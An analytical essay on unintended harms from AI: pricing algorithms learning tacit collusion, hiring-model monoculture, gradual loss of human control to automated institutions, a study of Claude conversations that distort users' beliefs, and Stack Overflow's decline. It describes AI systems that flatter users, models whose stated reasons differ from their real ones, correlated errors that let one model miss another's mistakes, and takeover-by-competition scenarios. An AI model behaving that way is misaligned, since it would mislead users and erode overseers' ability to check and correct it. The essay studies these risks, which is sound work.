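*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies pricing software in a real market, German petrol retail, where the software became widely available in 2017. It uses the prices that stations must report to a public database.

Petrol stations do not announce that they have bought pricing software, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) infers it from sudden changes in their behaviour. The paper measures how often each station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to the weather. It counts a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures fell within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

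Better-run stations might both buy software and earn more, which would make the software look more effective than it is. To reduce this problem, the researchers estimated each station's adoption from how many other stations of its brand had adopted the software, reasoning that headquarters often helps to pay for new technology. On this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent. A margin is the difference between price and cost, so the percentage increase in the pump price was much smaller. A margin of 8 cents a litre would rise to a little over 9.

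The differences between local markets are more informative than the average. Stations with no nearby competitor gained nothing from the software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and then by almost 40 per cent. If the software had merely forecast demand better, it should also have helped isolated stations and lone adopters in two-station markets. Adopters also became quicker to match a competitor's price cut but no quicker to follow a price increase, which is consistent with retaliation.

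The estimates have changed since an early draft by Assad and her co-authors, which put the average increase at 9 per cent and the increase for pairs of adopters at 28 per cent. The method would also give misleading results if a brand's headquarters did something else to raise margins when it introduced the software. Nobody outside the industry knows which program each station used. Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations had the same program, their prices may have risen because they shared a supplier, not because separate programs learned to retaliate. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software to find out, and stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies.

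### What competition law forbids

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids monopolising a market and making agreements that restrain trade, but it does not forbid high prices as such. A seller may watch a competitor's price and match it, as long as the two have not agreed to do so. European law likewise requires some form of agreement or coordination. Clark and Ershov conclude that a company that adopts pricing software on its own breaks competition law in hardly any country, even if tacit collusion follows.

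Courts had practical reasons for this rule. High prices can have innocent causes, such as high costs, and when people collude tacitly, their strategy exists only in their heads. The second reason is weaker when programs set prices, because an investigator can run a program in a simulated market and see how it responds to a price cut.

The best-known American case concerns RealPage, which supplies competing landlords with software that recommends rents. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the government claims that the software used these landlords' private data to set rents, in breach of both parts of the Sherman Act. ProPublica reports that, according to prosecutors, one landlord raised rents by more than 25 per cent within 11 months of adopting the software. If landlords used it in order to raise rents together, as tenants alleged in their own lawsuits, they intended the high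 rents. A landlord who only wanted help with pricing did not intend a citywide increase, but may well have known that the software drew on competitors' data.

RealPage agreed to settle with the government in November 2025. According to Real Estate News (2025), the proposed terms required it to:

- stop using competitors' private information to determine rents;
- stop training its models on data from current leases;
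- avoid models that cover an area smaller than a state;
- remove or redesign features that limit price cuts.

The Justice Department said that "competing companies must make independent pricing decisions" whatever tools they use. In October 2026, a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in the tenants' case (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Some claims continue. A group of states wants to pursue RealPage separately (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*), and a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the District of Columbia's case (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). The settlements change what RealPage and its customers do, but they do not bind other companies or decide a point of law.

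California and New York changed their laws in 2025. California's statute, in force since January 2026, forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. It also makes it easier to sue over such conduct. New York's statute covers only housing but is stricter. It forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that pools data from several landlords, even if the data are public.

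Neither law does much about Fish and colleagues' merchants, because they have not made an agreement, coerced anyone or rented out apartments. Their programs read public prices, so limits on private data would not affect them. The legal changes so far deal with a shared supplier, and the law still largely does not cover programs that learn separately to keep prices high.

### When everyone uses the same model

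A shared model can do harm even if it handles no private data and nobody gains from its mistakes. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant one time in five. The chance that all ten reject the same person depends on how they screen:

| Screening method | Chance that a good applicant gets no offer |
|---|---|
| **Ten methods with independent errors** | 0.2¹⁰, about 1 in 10 million |
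| **Two models with independent errors, five employers each** | 0.2², or 1 in 25 |
| **One shared model** | 1 in 5 |

Applicants receive an average of two rejections out of ten in every row, so an auditor who examined each employer separately would find no difference. The shared model concentrates the rejections on the same people. If one employer switched to its own method, the chance of getting no offer anywhere would fall from 1 in 5 to 1 in 25, though many applicants would have an offer only from that employer. A single actor can therefore relieve monoculture much more easily than a price war or an arms race.

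Human recruiters do not make independent errors either. Many of them distrust a career gap or an unfamiliar university, so the true figure without software is far higher than one in ten million. The harm from monoculture is the difference between that figure and the figure with a shared model, and calculating it requires knowing how similar recruiters' mistakes were before the software was introduced. One advantage of a shared model is that correcting a fault corrects it for every employer.

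In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) point out that one biased model could distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once. They distinguish this from several models failing together because their training data or designs are similar. An employer that avoids the market leader's model may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

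The economists and computer scientists who study monoculture have also found a less obvious cost. In their 2021 paper *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that a shared algorithm can lead to worse hiring overall even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. A simplified example shows how. Two firms each want to hire the one outstanding person among many ordinary applicants, and chance decides which firm chooses first. A firm's own staff put the outstanding person at the top of their list half the time. A program that both firms can buy does so 70 per cent of the time, and gives both the same list. Anyone who misses the top ends up too far down to be hired. Firm A's chance of hiring the outstanding person is:

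| | Firm B relies on its staff | Firm B uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A relies on its staff** | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| **Firm A uses the program** | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the program, whatever the other does, so both buy it. Each then has a 35 per cent chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, down from 37.5 per cent when both relied on their staff. The candidate's chance of getting a job falls from 75 per cent to 70, because the second firm no longer has an independent chance to notice someone the first has missed.

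This is a prisoner's dilemma, but it occurs only when the program is moderately better than people. If it succeeded 80 per cent of the time, both firms would be right to share it. At 60 per cent, a firm whose rival used the program would do better with its own staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such cases exist for several standard models of error, but they do not show that the cases are common.

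Monoculture among language models is more serious when their mistakes are more alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If three wrong answers were equally tempting, two models would match by chance 33 per cent of the time. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same trend that year in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, and warned that a model may overlook another model's errors if it makes the same ones.

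Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since a misleading option or a faulty answer key would lead strong models to the same "wrong" answer. The 60 per cent figure also does not apply directly to the hiring example. There is only one way to reject a good applicant, so the relevant figure is how often two models reject the same one. If the second model rejected half of the good applicants rejected by the first, both would reject 10 per cent of good applicants, compared with 20 per cent for a single model and 4 per cent for both if their errors were independent.

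### Whether the causes apply to programs

Merton and Boudon wrote about people, who can foresee and want a result, unlike a pricing program that consists of a table of 3,375 numbers. Some of Merton's causes still describe the simulations well. When Calvano and colleagues gave their programs new partners, the programs at first kept choosing prices that had worked against the old ones, the error Merton attributed to habit. They also had no information about the new partners. Another of Merton's causes, immediate interest, unexpectedly helps customers here, because a program that counts only present profit cannot sustain high prices.

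Fish and colleagues suggest that language models may learn to avoid price wars partly from published research and court cases about collusion. If so, each new warning about this behaviour could strengthen it by adding to the training data. They offer this explanation as a possibility, since nobody can yet trace such behaviour to particular documents.

These labels explain only why a program chose badly by its own measure, which was profit. The program did not account for harm to customers because the people who chose that measure left it out. A merchant who trusts ChatGPT's reassurance is unaware of the harm, while one who has read the research and leaves the program running knowingly accepts it.

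Boudon's scheme needs less adjustment because it requires only actors with aims, which the firms using the programs have. It also separates the two problems in this section. Sellers that charge high prices achieve their aims at their customers' expense, so they have no reason to ask for a rule against doing so. The two firms that share a hiring program both do worse than before, so they might welcome a rule.

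It is harder to say whether a learned strategy counts as an intention. One test is whether the plan would fail without the result. Retaliation passes this test in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, because programs that cannot retaliate lose most of the extra profit. But the test applies only if there is a plan, and the program's table contains no description of a rival, a threat or a future price. Selection is enough to explain the strategy, as it is for a chatbot that flatters because training kept the flattering versions. Calling the strategy an intention does not help predict what the program will do.

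The case for intention is stronger for language models, which write down an outcome to avoid and choose different prices when someone changes what they have written. This suggests that a model can aim to prevent a price war, but not that it aims to overcharge anyone. A model's written reasons are also not always its real ones. Its goal also came from outside the model. Darius and colleagues observed in late 2025 that no software agent yet set its own goals without an overall goal from its developers.

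Even if the model had an intention, that would not make the prices illegal, because under competition law their legality depends on whether the sellers agreed. It would not excuse the seller either. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, told competition lawyers in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A company may still be held responsible for the prices its program sets, even if it cannot explain how the program sets them.

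## Gradual loss of human control without a decision to give it up

Customers overcharged because of pricing software can still complain to a regulator, and voters can demand a new law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger et al., 2025) argues that many small, sensible decisions to use AI could take away this ability to respond. Companies, governments and cultural institutions would stop depending on people and then gradually stop serving them, until humanity had no real influence over its own future. No AI system would need to seize power for this to happen. According to the paper, the process could end in human extinction.

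Their argument has five steps:

- Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's labour and consent.
- AI reduces that need.
- Competition rewards companies and states that replace people with AI.
- Changes in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.
- The loss may become irreversible.

### Why it matters to be needed

A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed. A general needs soldiers who will obey, and an employer needs staff who won't walk out. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence protects people, as do their votes and their choices as consumers. The dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

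States that depend on oil revenue are the nearest comparison. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, argues that such states lose their incentive to look after their citizens, and describes most people in countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. The description is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend heavily on their citizens, though those citizens lack a say in how they are governed. Norway also has a lot of oil but is a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. The comparison therefore suggests that people who aren't needed may lose influence, but not that they must lose it or will go hungry.

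One historical objection to Kulveit and colleagues' claim is that slave plantations depended entirely on their workers yet treated them terribly. The claim can still be true, because dependence gives people power only if they can withhold what they supply, and slave owners used violence to prevent that. But then being needed is only one of several conditions for good treatment, and it is uncertain how much people would lose if that condition alone disappeared.

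*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models several AIs bidding for human cooperation. The bidding raises the share of resources that people receive while the AIs depend on that cooperation. Once they no longer do, its value falls to zero however many AIs there are, so more competition would not restore people's bargaining power. People would then have to rely on AIs that cared about them, and each of those AIs would still prefer that another one provide for people.

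### Living on property instead of wages

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but expects them to keep owning companies and other assets. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. Governments can tax any money AI systems do earn at more than 50 per cent and give the proceeds to people. Since relatively few people own much, Davidson expects power to become concentrated in a small group, but he sees little reason for that group to lose it too.

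One reply is that owners depend on a state to enforce their rights. Someone who loses their savings will probably manage if they can still work, but someone who lives entirely on savings or state payments may not manage if they lose that income. People would therefore become most dependent on their government's protection at a time when it had little need for them. For this reason, *Position* recommends taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so.

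Another reply is that legal authority can outlast real power. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how much it collects or how the government spends it. The British monarchy is a poor precedent for a loss of power that nobody notices, however, because Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649, and his son James II lost the throne to an invasion in 1688.

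A less noticeable loss of control might begin with advice from AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that organisations increasingly take their stated goals from plans that AI has written. It mentions a team of engineers who charge $900 an hour to help companies run AI analysts and plan their use of AI. This shows that companies will pay a lot for such help, but not that their directors have stopped judging the advice.

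### Critch's automated companies

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch described how competition could displace people. In his story, technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, first in materials, property, construction and utilities. They build factories with robots, and within a few years they have replaced nearly all their staff, who receive generous retirement packages.

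At first, people enjoy plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to take the companies to court because competition law focuses on harm to consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely keeping it content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

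Critch then changes who does what. In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and the others have to follow or fall behind. All the versions end the same way. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to continue whichever actors carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front.

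The one-actor test for structural risk doesn't explain why a change in one actor's behaviour would fail to help. Critch looks for the mechanism that keeps the process going in the same direction, which here is competition. Competition removes slower producers whatever their reasons for being slow. This is a form of selection, so the explanation doesn't need to assume that the market has a purpose. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, wrote as tkgilbert that roles such as producer and consumer explain these outcomes better than particular actors do. In Boudon's terms, though, such a market is a system of interdependence rather than a system of roles.

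This scenario depends on how much it costs a company to keep serving people. Suppose that companies which reinvest all their profits grow by 20 per cent a year. Companies that start at the same size but spend 1 per cent of their profits on supporting people grow by 19.8 per cent a year, and after 50 years they are still 92 per cent as large as their rivals. If they spend a quarter of their profits, they grow by 15 per cent a year and end up only 12 per cent as large.

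Competition gives more reason to expect people to lose control than to starve. Feeding and housing everyone might cost a rich, automated economy very little, but letting people check its decisions could cost much more, because a company that waits a day for approval may lose the contract to one that answers in a second.

### Whether good AI would warn its users

A company's AI might detect the danger and warn the board. Davidson thinks that if developers learn to make AI do what its users want, the leaders of the main countries and AI companies will have truthful assistants that warn them of disaster. He thinks these leaders could agree fairly easily because there are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI can help them negotiate.

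But a board can hear the warning and still tell its AI to stop asking for approval, because every check costs the company business. The AI then follows the board's instructions, even though the board would prefer that the company and all its rivals slow down. An agreement to slow down would also have to settle who gives up what, and there may be no division that everyone considers fair.

Human control also depends on whom the AI serves. A government's AI might pursue a ministry's aims even when the minister in charge would prefer something else. A minister who noticed could change the AI's instructions, which weakens the argument, but a minister who has come to depend on the same AI to explain what the ministry is doing may be less likely to notice.

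Davidson himself suggests how warnings might fail. In the most persuasive version of the argument he can construct, about 20 leading developers compete, and hundreds of other companies adapt their models for sale. The AI systems don't seek power, but they don't fully represent their users either. People who profit from the systems adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as that AI deserves a growing share of resources. They choose assistants that play down the danger, and dismiss anyone who uses a more truthful one. Davidson finds this possible but not likely. He guesses that a scenario in which developers solve the technical problem of alignment but all people still lose power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

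### How one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human control in one area to cause losses in others. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence governments, which could then weaken the rules that protect people's incomes. Culture could also change. Movements that taught their members to stop working or having children used to die out or lose to more productive rivals, but Davidson agrees that this limit would weaken if AI did the work.

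He still expects people to keep control of culture as long as they have the money, because AI would have to produce what they want to buy. If AI exploited some people, they would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. But culture also shapes what people want, so a company that makes most of the films, songs and jokes a child encounters has some influence over what that child will later pay for.

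The connections can also work in people's favour. Voters who lose their jobs may elect a government that taxes AI companies, and the money may pay for newspapers that criticise those companies. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. They barely discuss organised resistance, although new technology has often provoked it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the textile workers did.

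Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls its companies. Differences like these let people learn from other countries if one makes a mistake. But in Critch's third version, strict countries relax their rules because lax ones are getting richer. Whether that happens depends on how far a country would fall behind by being careful, which nobody knows.

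### Whether people could take control back

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Dependence alone isn't enough. A city depends on its water company, for instance, but its council can still replace the managers.

A slow process gives people time to act, and Google DeepMind includes this in its definition of structural risk. Davidson goes further and suggests leaving most of the work on the problem until later, when people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help.

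Waiting is risky because people may lose the means of stopping the process as it advances. A strike threatens a factory only while the factory needs workers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated weapons may not need soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help security forces hold off a revolt. The British government defeated the loom-breakers with troops and the threat of execution even though it still needed their labour. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the harm is still small and fewer people see a reason to resist.

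### Whether someone is choosing

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional. Yet *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, which treats the danger as very serious, describes people "voluntarily" granting AI more and more power. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

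Both descriptions can be right. A minister who replaces tax inspectors with software has decided something about tax inspectors, but nobody has asked her or anyone else whether people should stop governing themselves. If she has read convincing forecasts of where such decisions lead, however, she has accepted a share of the risk, and the result is one of de Zwart's trade-offs.

### What conversations with Claude reveal

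No society has yet stopped needing people's work, so nobody can test the whole argument directly. The largest related study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), is about individuals. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and two of their colleagues had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations and rate them for three risks: that a user would come to believe something false, let Claude make moral judgements for them, or hand over personal decisions.

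A severe risk of false belief appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two severe risks were rarer. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. There were also signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, since many people who regret taking advice never go back to say so.

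Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average. This was true even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. This is some evidence that people may prefer an assistant that doesn't tell them the truth. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the mix of users leaving ratings may have changed.

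The measurements are also rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of test cases, but the scale had only four levels, so a "mild" rating counted as close to a "moderate" one. The study covers one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately.

Even perfect measurements would fall well short of establishing the claim about society. Someone can let a chatbot make their romantic decisions while their employer and government still need them, and a society could lose control of its institutions even if every chatbot gave excellent personal advice. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the loss Kulveit and colleagues describe is more permanent and more widespread. They suggest one possible link: teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work without it, and if AI distorts what those teams value, more of the economy's work will stop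 reflecting what people want. Their study didn't measure this competition. Evidence that companies lose customers when they keep human checks, or that governments neglect voters as income from wages falls, would bear on the argument more directly.

### Which causes the argument needs

The argument depends on a composition effect, since the loss of control comes from many separate decisions to replace people. Ignorance and error would make that loss more likely, but the argument doesn't require them. Basic values could contribute if people came to believe that AI deserved to take over.

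*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) attributes the loss of control mainly to short-sighted policy, which resembles Merton's "immediate interest". Institutions treat human judgement as too slow and pass more decisions to AI. People then lose the skill to challenge those decisions, which makes their judgement seem even less worth waiting for. This could well happen in a government department, but even a far-sighted company might automate if it would otherwise go bankrupt.

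The process could therefore continue among thousands of competing companies even if everyone foresaw the outcome. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes a trap like the prisoner's dilemma, in which all the firms in a market expand although all would prefer that everyone held back. In its model, this happens only if each firm still gains by expanding after all its rivals have expanded. Forecasts could still help by persuading voters to demand a rule that applies to every company. A forecast would then help prevent the outcome it predicted, as Merton thought Marx's had.

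Foresight would make more difference to a few powerful leaders, who could see their own loss of power coming and act to prevent it. They might still fail to agree, especially in a close race like the one in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Some might knowingly accept a bargain that kept them rich and powerful for life and left AI in charge afterwards. But leaders who understood the danger would probably protect their own position first, and could do so without protecting anyone else's. Foresight therefore does least to weaken the version of the argument that Davidson finds more plausible, in which most people lose control and a few keep it.

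## Finding the cause in a real case

Merton called his causes factors, and warned that none explains a concrete case by itself. Later sociologists used his list but hardly argued with one another about it, whereas his idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy set off a visible debate. Mica found that some accepted the list, while others extended it, absorbed it into their own schemes, turned it into a list of something else, or dropped it for another author's. They rarely cited one another's changes. The list is therefore well known but not well tested, and two careful people might use it to classify the same harm differently.

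### Five questions

An investigator can make the sorting more reliable by asking the same questions in the same order:

| Question | What the answer suggests |
|---|---|
| **Did anyone aim at the harm?** | If so, that person intended it, and the other questions apply only to everyone else |
| **Did anyone foresee it?** | If so, they knowingly accepted it |
| **Would better knowledge have changed the act?** | If so, the cause is ignorance, or error if the actor had the facts but misjudged them |
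| **Would a longer view of the actor's own interest have changed it?** | If so, the cause is immediate interest |
| **Would one actor's restraint have changed the outcome?** | If not, the harm is a composition effect |

The questions don't cover everything on Merton's list. An actor who would have gone ahead regardless of the results may have been following a basic value. A harm that grew after someone forecast it may be partly due to the forecast.

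The investigator first has to check that the act caused the result and that the result is a harm. The classification then depends on whose act the investigator is examining, and when it took place. A company may be ignorant of a harm in one year and knowingly accept it in the next.

### The decline of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. Anyone can read the answers, so one reply may help thousands of people who never post. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, answers many of the same questions privately and within seconds.

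PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives counts from the site's own public database:

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| **2016** | 2,183,926 |
| **2018** | 1,876,061 |
| **2022** | 1,336,266 |
| **2023** | 788,512 |
| **2024** | 398,648 |
| **2025** | 108,981 |
| **2026, January to July** | 12,322 |

The site was shrinking before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the decline to about 2014, when monthly questions peaked, although the yearly total peaked in 2016. One suspected reason is that the site treated newcomers harshly. PPC Land mentions research on 968 posts by new users, 49 per cent of which met obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained negative votes. But from 2018 to 2022 the number of questions fell by only about 8 per cent a year. At that rate, users would still have asked about a million questions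 in 2025, more than nine times the actual number.

A trend can change for many reasons, so *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users were less likely to switch to ChatGPT. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at then. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15 per cent relative to the other sites. By the end of April 2023, the gap was about 25 per cent.

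The researchers consider 25 per cent a minimum, because ChatGPT probably drew some users away from the comparison sites too. Burtch and colleagues, whose work they cite, used a different method and found a fall of roughly 20 per cent within 15 weeks. The margin of error around the 15 per cent average is wide, from about 5 to 24 per cent. For questions alone, the average fall was 10 per cent, and the evidence for it was weaker.

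The comparison also became unreliable after May 2023 because language models improved at mathematics and became available in Russia and China. ChatGPT very probably caused part of the early decline, but the comparison cannot show how much of the later collapse was due to AI.

### Whether the decline is a harm

Programmers who switched to ChatGPT presumably did so because it suited them. If the site lost only simple questions that a chatbot answers well, the public may have lost little.

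Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, offer some support for this view. They had an AI model rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Before ChatGPT, about a third of questions were basic, but three years later only about 7 per cent were. Advanced questions rose from about 15 to 54 per cent of the total. The fall in easier questions was concentrated in popular subjects, where language models have the most text to learn from.

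These figures, however, are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. If Python questions declined in line with the rest of the site, the number of advanced questions fell by about 70 per cent between 2022 and 2025, even though their share more than tripled. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found that users' votes on posts hardly changed in the first six months, which suggests that people stopped writing good posts as well as poor ones.

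The public loses the answers that now appear only in private conversations. Other programmers cannot read or correct them, and only the companies that run the chatbots can learn from them. New developers then have less open data to help them compete.

In theory, even the people who switched could end up worse off. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2024) models a chatbot that competes with a public forum and learns from it. The chatbot is better at first, so people leave the forum. Without new questions and answers to learn from, the chatbot becomes worse at explaining new software, and by then the forum has declined too. The title refers to the finding that a new road can make journeys slower because of how drivers respond to it. The paper proves that every user can end up worse off in its model, but it doesn't show that programmers actually have. That would be true only if chatbots gave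 worse help with new software than a busy forum would have given, and counting questions cannot show this.

### Three actors with different answers

The five questions give different results for a programmer who asks ChatGPT instead of posting, for OpenAI when it released ChatGPT, and for Stack Overflow's managers, who left a harsh system of moderation largely in place:

| | A programmer | OpenAI | Stack Overflow's managers |
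|---|---|---|---|
| **Aimed at the harm?** | No | Probably not | No |
| **Foresaw it?** | Usually not | Unknown in 2022, probably by late 2023 | Apparently not |
| **Would better knowledge have changed the act?** | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Perhaps |
| **Would a longer view have changed it?** | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| **Would restraint or reform have changed the outcome?** | No | Perhaps in 2022, hardly by 2024 | Perhaps a little |

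OpenAI wanted programmers to use ChatGPT, which meant some were bound to spend less time on other sites. But its plan did not require Stack Overflow to decline. A busy forum supplied useful training data, and in 2024 OpenAI made an agreement with Stack Overflow to use its content. The decline may have helped OpenAI by leaving its rivals with less open data, but as with Elster's employers, that benefit does not prove that OpenAI intended the decline.

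The harm was foreseeable early on. In July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, the same three researchers published a first version of their study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, warning that the shift would limit the open data that people and models could learn from. Other scholars had already described a "paradox of re-use", in which Google's summaries of Wikipedia articles gave people less reason to visit Wikipedia. This work doesn't show what OpenAI's managers expected in 2022.

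Stack Overflow's managers seem to have made an error of prediction. In a 2023 blog post about its traffic, the company argued that AI would bring more people into programming, and that they would come to the site with new questions. The argument had some basis, since Han and colleagues found that questions about OpenAI's own programming tools grew almost 19-fold as a share of all Python questions, though only to 0.15 per cent. Companies have commercial reasons to sound hopeful in public, so the managers may have been more worried than the post suggests.

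Knowing more would hardly have changed what an individual programmer did. Someone who has to fix a program by the afternoon gains a lot from an instant answer, and one more post would not save the forum. Thinking further ahead would not help either, because one person's contributions would not slow the archive's decline, just as one shopper's choices do not slow rising prices.

OpenAI had more reason to think ahead, because its models needed new material to learn from. If its managers ignored that need in their hurry to attract users, immediate interest was a cause. But they may have expected to buy data or learn from users' conversations, in which case they had considered the future and were content with it.

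The answer to the last question changed over time. In 2022 OpenAI could probably have delayed the decline by holding ChatGPT back. By 2024 the harm had become structural, because so many companies offered similar models that withdrawing one would have sent most of its users to another.

The decline may also have reinforced itself. Experienced users cut back more on answering questions than on asking them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering brought less recognition once fewer people visited. With fewer people willing to answer, others had even less reason to ask. Stack Overflow might have slowed the decline by treating newcomers better, but nobody knows by how much.

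For the programmers, the decline is therefore a composition effect, and a perverse one if it is harmful at all. Error probably explains part of Stack Overflow's response, and immediate interest may explain part of OpenAI's haste.

### Why the causes have no fixed shares

Often no one can say what percentage of the decline each cause explains, because one cause can strengthen another. Harsh moderation drove few people away while they had nowhere better to go, but a chatbot that never scolds anyone gave them an alternative.

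Suppose the site would have lost 10 of every 100 questions to harsh moderation alone, 40 to chatbots alone, and 80 to both together. Without chatbots, it would have kept 70 of the 80 questions it lost, and with kinder moderation it would have kept 40. These add up to 110, more than the whole loss, so they cannot be shares of it. Whittlestone and her co-author's objection to asking what proportion of AI risk is structural therefore also applies to Merton's causes.

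An investigator can still list every cause that made a substantial difference and estimate the effect of removing each one.

### Four other ways to sort AI risks

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale harms by accountability. If no unified group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for the technology, the harm falls under "diffusion of responsibility". If a group is accountable, the category depends on what it expected and intended. The harm is "bigger than expected" if the group did not expect a major effect on society, "worse than expected" if it expected a major effect but not a substantial risk, and the result of "willful indifference" if it expected the risk but did not mean to do harm. Intended harms are weaponisation by criminals or by states.

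This scheme has a place for every harm and directs attention to whoever should answer for it, while sorting by cause does neither. Critch and Russell admit that a complete scheme can still be useless, for example if it sorts harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month.

Their scheme is least informative about harms with no single accountable group. In one of their stories, employers reject people because an algorithm predicts they will be arrested. Some of those people cannot find work and steal to survive, and their arrests confirm the prediction. In another, automated companies compete until nobody can control them, as in Critch's earlier story. Both are cases of diffusion of responsibility, but they work differently. An employer could expose the false prediction by hiring some of the people the algorithm rated badly, whereas the companies would keep competing even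 if everyone understood the danger.

Composition effects also appear elsewhere in the scheme. If a chatbot sends one person to Central Park for lunch, that person has a pleasant walk, but if a million copies give the same advice, the park fills up. Critch and Russell discuss this example under harms that are bigger than expected.

Kilian classifies harms by whether social conditions or the technology came first, with a third category for feedback loops. Social conditions come first when programmers' custom of publishing their work puts a powerful model in the hands of a hostile group, and the technology comes first when social media algorithms push users towards more extreme content. This approach follows a harm as it develops. The five questions do this badly because they examine one decision at a time. For example, Stack Overflow's answers helped train the chatbots that later drew its users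 away, and examining any single actor's decision would not reveal that loop.

Kilian concedes that his sorting is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", and the Stack Overflow case would fit any of his three categories. The categories also do not separate intended harms from unintended ones. For example, he counts the use of AI to design a biological weapon as a case where the technology came first, although whoever designs such a weapon probably means to do harm.

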